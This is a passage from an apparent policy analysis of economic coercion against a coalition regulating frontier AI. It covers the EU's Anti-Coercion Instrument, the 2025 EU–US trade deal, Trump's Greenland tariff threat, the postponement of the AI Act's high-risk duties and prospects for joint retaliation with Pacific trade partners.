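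Alternative supplies cost more and sometimes don't exist. Luisa Santos of the employers' group BusinessEurope told Euronews that diversification was "not an option" for some rare earths until new sources appeared, according to Antena 3's *Bruxelles-ul pregătește un instrument împotriva dependenței de China*.

AI is hard to stockpile. Chips lose much of their value within a few years, and a government cannot store access to a model that runs on a company's servers. It could keep spare computing capacity and an open-weight model for essential services, but these would be a poor substitute for the best cyber-defence tools.

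### Narrower demands

A coalition can give others less reason to attack it by asking for less. The United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement with 11 other countries, in 2017. The others suspended 22 provisions that mattered mainly to the United States, most of which its negotiators had wanted, and brought the rest of the agreement into force the next year. As Emerson notes, none of the 11 followed the United States out.

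A group that only wanted to share incident reports would not delay any developer's releases, so Washington or Beijing would gain little by breaking it up. The European Commission already plans to work with like-minded partners on model evaluation, verification and early warning.

Narrowing a demand under threat is more dangerous. The members may keep some useful terms, but the outsider learns that a threat produced a concession and has reason to threaten again. A coalition would do better to choose its minimum demand before anyone threatens it.

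### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

Joint retaliation targets the outside state applying pressure, not the coalition's members. Tariffs imposed by Lithuania alone would hardly affect China, but a group that retaliates on behalf of each member can make a threat expensive to carry out. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument applies this idea to a market of 450 million people. The Commission proposed it in December 2021, shortly after China began blocking Lithuanian goods, and it took effect on 27 December 2023. It covers cases where a foreign state restricts trade or investment, or threatens to, in order to push the EU or a member state into a particular policy.

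The procedure has four steps, which The Independent's *What are EU anti-coercion instruments?* and Al Jazeera describe:

1. **Examination.** The Commission investigates on its own initiative or after a request, normally for no more than four months.
2. **Finding.** If the Commission concludes that there is coercion, the member states have eight to ten weeks to confirm it. This takes a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 states with 65 per cent of the EU's population.
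3. **Negotiation.** The Commission asks the foreign government to stop and can propose talks, mediation or arbitration.
4. **Response.** If that fails, the Commission can impose countermeasures, subject to another vote by member states. They should take effect within three months.

Besides tariffs, the countermeasures include limits on imports, investment, intellectual property rights and access to public contracts worth about €2 trillion a year. The EU could also restrict digital services, in which the United States sells more to Europe than it buys. Restricting American AI services would hurt European users too, so the threat would be more believable if those users had alternatives.

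The whole process can take up to a year, too long to protect a government that must decide over a weekend, as Canada did about its digital tax.

### The EU–US trade deal of 2025

The EU had this instrument in the summer of 2025, when Trump threatened a 30 per cent tariff on European goods from 1 August. It had also prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, but it used neither. On 27 July von der Leyen and Trump agreed at Turnberry, in Scotland, on a 15 per cent tariff for most European exports, and a joint statement on 21 August set out the terms.

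The EU agreed to abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods. It said it intended to buy $750 billion of American energy by 2028 and at least $40 billion of American AI chips, and expected European companies to invest $600 billion in the United States. The two sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not charge large online services for their use of telecoms networks. The statement did not mention the AI Act, and the Commission insisted that its digital laws had not been up for negotiation.

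The EU's common trade policy prevented separate deals. No member could accept a lower tariff in return for breaking with the others, which is what several Latin American governments could hope for after Cancún. But the EU still settled for lopsided terms. Maroš Šefčovič, its trade commissioner, explained that security and Ukraine were at stake as well as trade. Negotiating tariffs together does not reduce the EU's dependence on the United States for military protection.

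Nor does it cover every forum. Greece and Cyprus broke with most EU members in the shipping vote two months later.

The deal brought only a short pause. In November 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. Schild's *US Coercion and EU Responses* treats this as economic coercion and suggests the Anti-Coercion Instrument as a possible reply. Weisel (2026), who was the chief US negotiator of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, points out in *How Middle Powers Are Responding to Trump's Tariff Shifts* that the legal status of such bilateral deals also became uncertain after the Supreme Court limited the president's tariff powers in February 2026.

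### Greenland and the unused instrument

In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with extra tariffs until the United States was allowed to buy Greenland, a territory of Denmark. The tariffs would have started at 10 per cent on 1 February and risen to 25 per cent on 1 June. Six of the countries were EU members that had sent troops to Greenland in support of Denmark. Bruegel's *The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026) called the threat an attempt to divide the EU and as clear a case of coercion as one could find.

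President Macron wanted to use the EU's anti-coercion instrument against the United States, and Antena 3's *Macron vrea "activarea instrumentului anti-coerciție" al UE împotriva SUA* noted that the European Parliament could also block its vote on the trade deal. This fits Putnam's account, in which a domestic parliament can give negotiators something to bargain with. Parliament asked the Commission to start the procedure, but the Commission held back while it negotiated, and Trump then softened his threats. By November 2026 the EU had still not used the instrument, according to Denar, a Macedonian site relaying Politico.

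The instrument's supporters can reply that it is meant to deter and may have worked without being used. The prospect of European countermeasures may have helped change Trump's position on Greenland. But the talks or domestic opposition could also have done so, and the instrument had not deterred him from making the threat.

*Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a study by the European trade institute GTPO, suggests why EU members leave the Anti-Coercion Instrument unused. The study documents 27 episodes of coercion against EU states since 2016. The states under direct pressure were never numerous enough to form the majority needed to confirm a finding of coercion. The broadest case involved seven states, and 12 members do not appear in the data. Most of the votes would therefore have to come from governments that were not under attack but might suffer in a trade war. Those governments can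 stop the process at the second step, before anyone has proposed a countermeasure.

Lukas Schaupp, who wrote the study, wants the Commission to make the finding alone and governments to vote on the response. This would help if governments are merely cautious, but not if most of them oppose any confrontation. *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) describes the main constraint as political rather than technical.

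In October 2026, France and Germany asked for a faster measure that would let the Commission act unless a qualified majority stopped it. In the broadest case in the GTPO data, the seven targeted states needed support from eight more governments. Under the Franco-German rule, opponents would have needed 15 of the other 20 governments to stop the Commission. The Commission planned to present a tool, tentatively named "ReadyEU", on 9 December, according to *EU reportedly nears new trade tool to restrict market access*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' account of a Bloomberg report.

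Denar describes the tool as aimed mainly at China. Infobae's *La Unión Europea prepara restricciones a las importaciones* (2026) reported that Beijing has already promised to retaliate against new discriminatory restrictions. It is unclear whether members would also support using the tool against the United States.

### The delay to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places strict duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, assessing credit and running critical infrastructure. Companies must manage risks, check their data and provide for human oversight. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for most such systems and a year later for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

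American pressure plausibly contributed to the reversal. Vice-President JD Vance attacked excessive AI regulation at the Paris summit in February 2025. In early July a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, and the reversal came after both the trade deal and Trump's August threat of tariffs over digital rules. In November the *Financial Times* reported that a senior EU official had said Brussels was "engaging" with the Trump administration about adjustments to the AI Act.

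European companies had been asking for a delay since before the trade deal. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, requested a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on Europe's competitiveness, called in September for a pause in the high-risk rules, and France and Germany backed a delay in November. The main reason the Commission gave was that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, which even a supporter of the law might have accepted as grounds for delay.

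The Commission had also proposed delaying the EU's sustainability reporting requirements for companies in February 2025, before Trump announced his general tariffs. The AI delay therefore looks like part of a wider retreat from regulation that had its own support in Europe.

The Commission's choice of what to delay is more informative. In the spring of 2025, the American government had objected to the code of practice for general-purpose models, whose leading developers are mostly American. The Commission instead proposed delaying the high-risk duties, which fall on a much wider range of companies, including European banks, hospitals and manufacturers. If it had mainly wanted to satisfy Washington, delaying the rules for general-purpose models would have been a more obvious concession. But this evidence is not decisive, because European companies had wanted those rules postponed as well,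 and the rules were already in force when the Commission made its proposal.

Lutnick made his demand about digital rules five days after the proposal, so the delay evidently did not satisfy him. European lobbying and the unfinished standards would probably have produced a delay without American pressure. That pressure may have made the delay longer or easier to agree on. There is no public evidence of an explicit exchange.

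The duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, are closer to what the September signatories want. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If a model poses a "systemic risk", which is presumed when training used more than 10^25 calculations, its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, as scheduled, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

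The law's binding form made some difference because, unlike a shared statement, it set duties that would take effect by default. The Commission needed the agreement of Parliament and the member states to suspend the high-risk duties. Getting it took eight months, and without it the duties would have started in August.

### Joint defence beyond the EU

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, urged middle powers at Davos in January 2026 to act together. He wanted to connect the EU with the successor to the Trans-Pacific Partnership, whose 12 members now include Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia. The two groups together account for 30 per cent of world trade and more than half of American trade. Emerson goes further and suggests that they discuss scenarios for joint retaliation against aggressive trade policies by the United States or China. He thinks even discussing such scenarios could have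 "a disciplining impact".

A commitment to respond jointly to economic coercion could deter the United States if Washington believed that Japan would accept losses over a threat to Denmark. Emerson proposes discussion without an obligation to respond, and Weisel finds that the governments involved do not want a bloc against the United States. They have concentrated on supply chains and common trade rules, and value cooperation with Washington. Wolf (2026), in *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance*, makes the more modest recommendation that the EU coordinate its countermeasures with close trading partners. The G7 created a platform for responding to economic coercion in 2023, but the United States belongs to it.

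Even a firm alliance between the EU and the Pacific group would not cover the whole coalition on frontier AI. Nine of the 20 countries that signed the September call belong to neither, including Kenya, South Africa and Norway. Norway was one of the eight countries that Trump threatened over Greenland, but it had no right to the EU's collective response because it is not a member.
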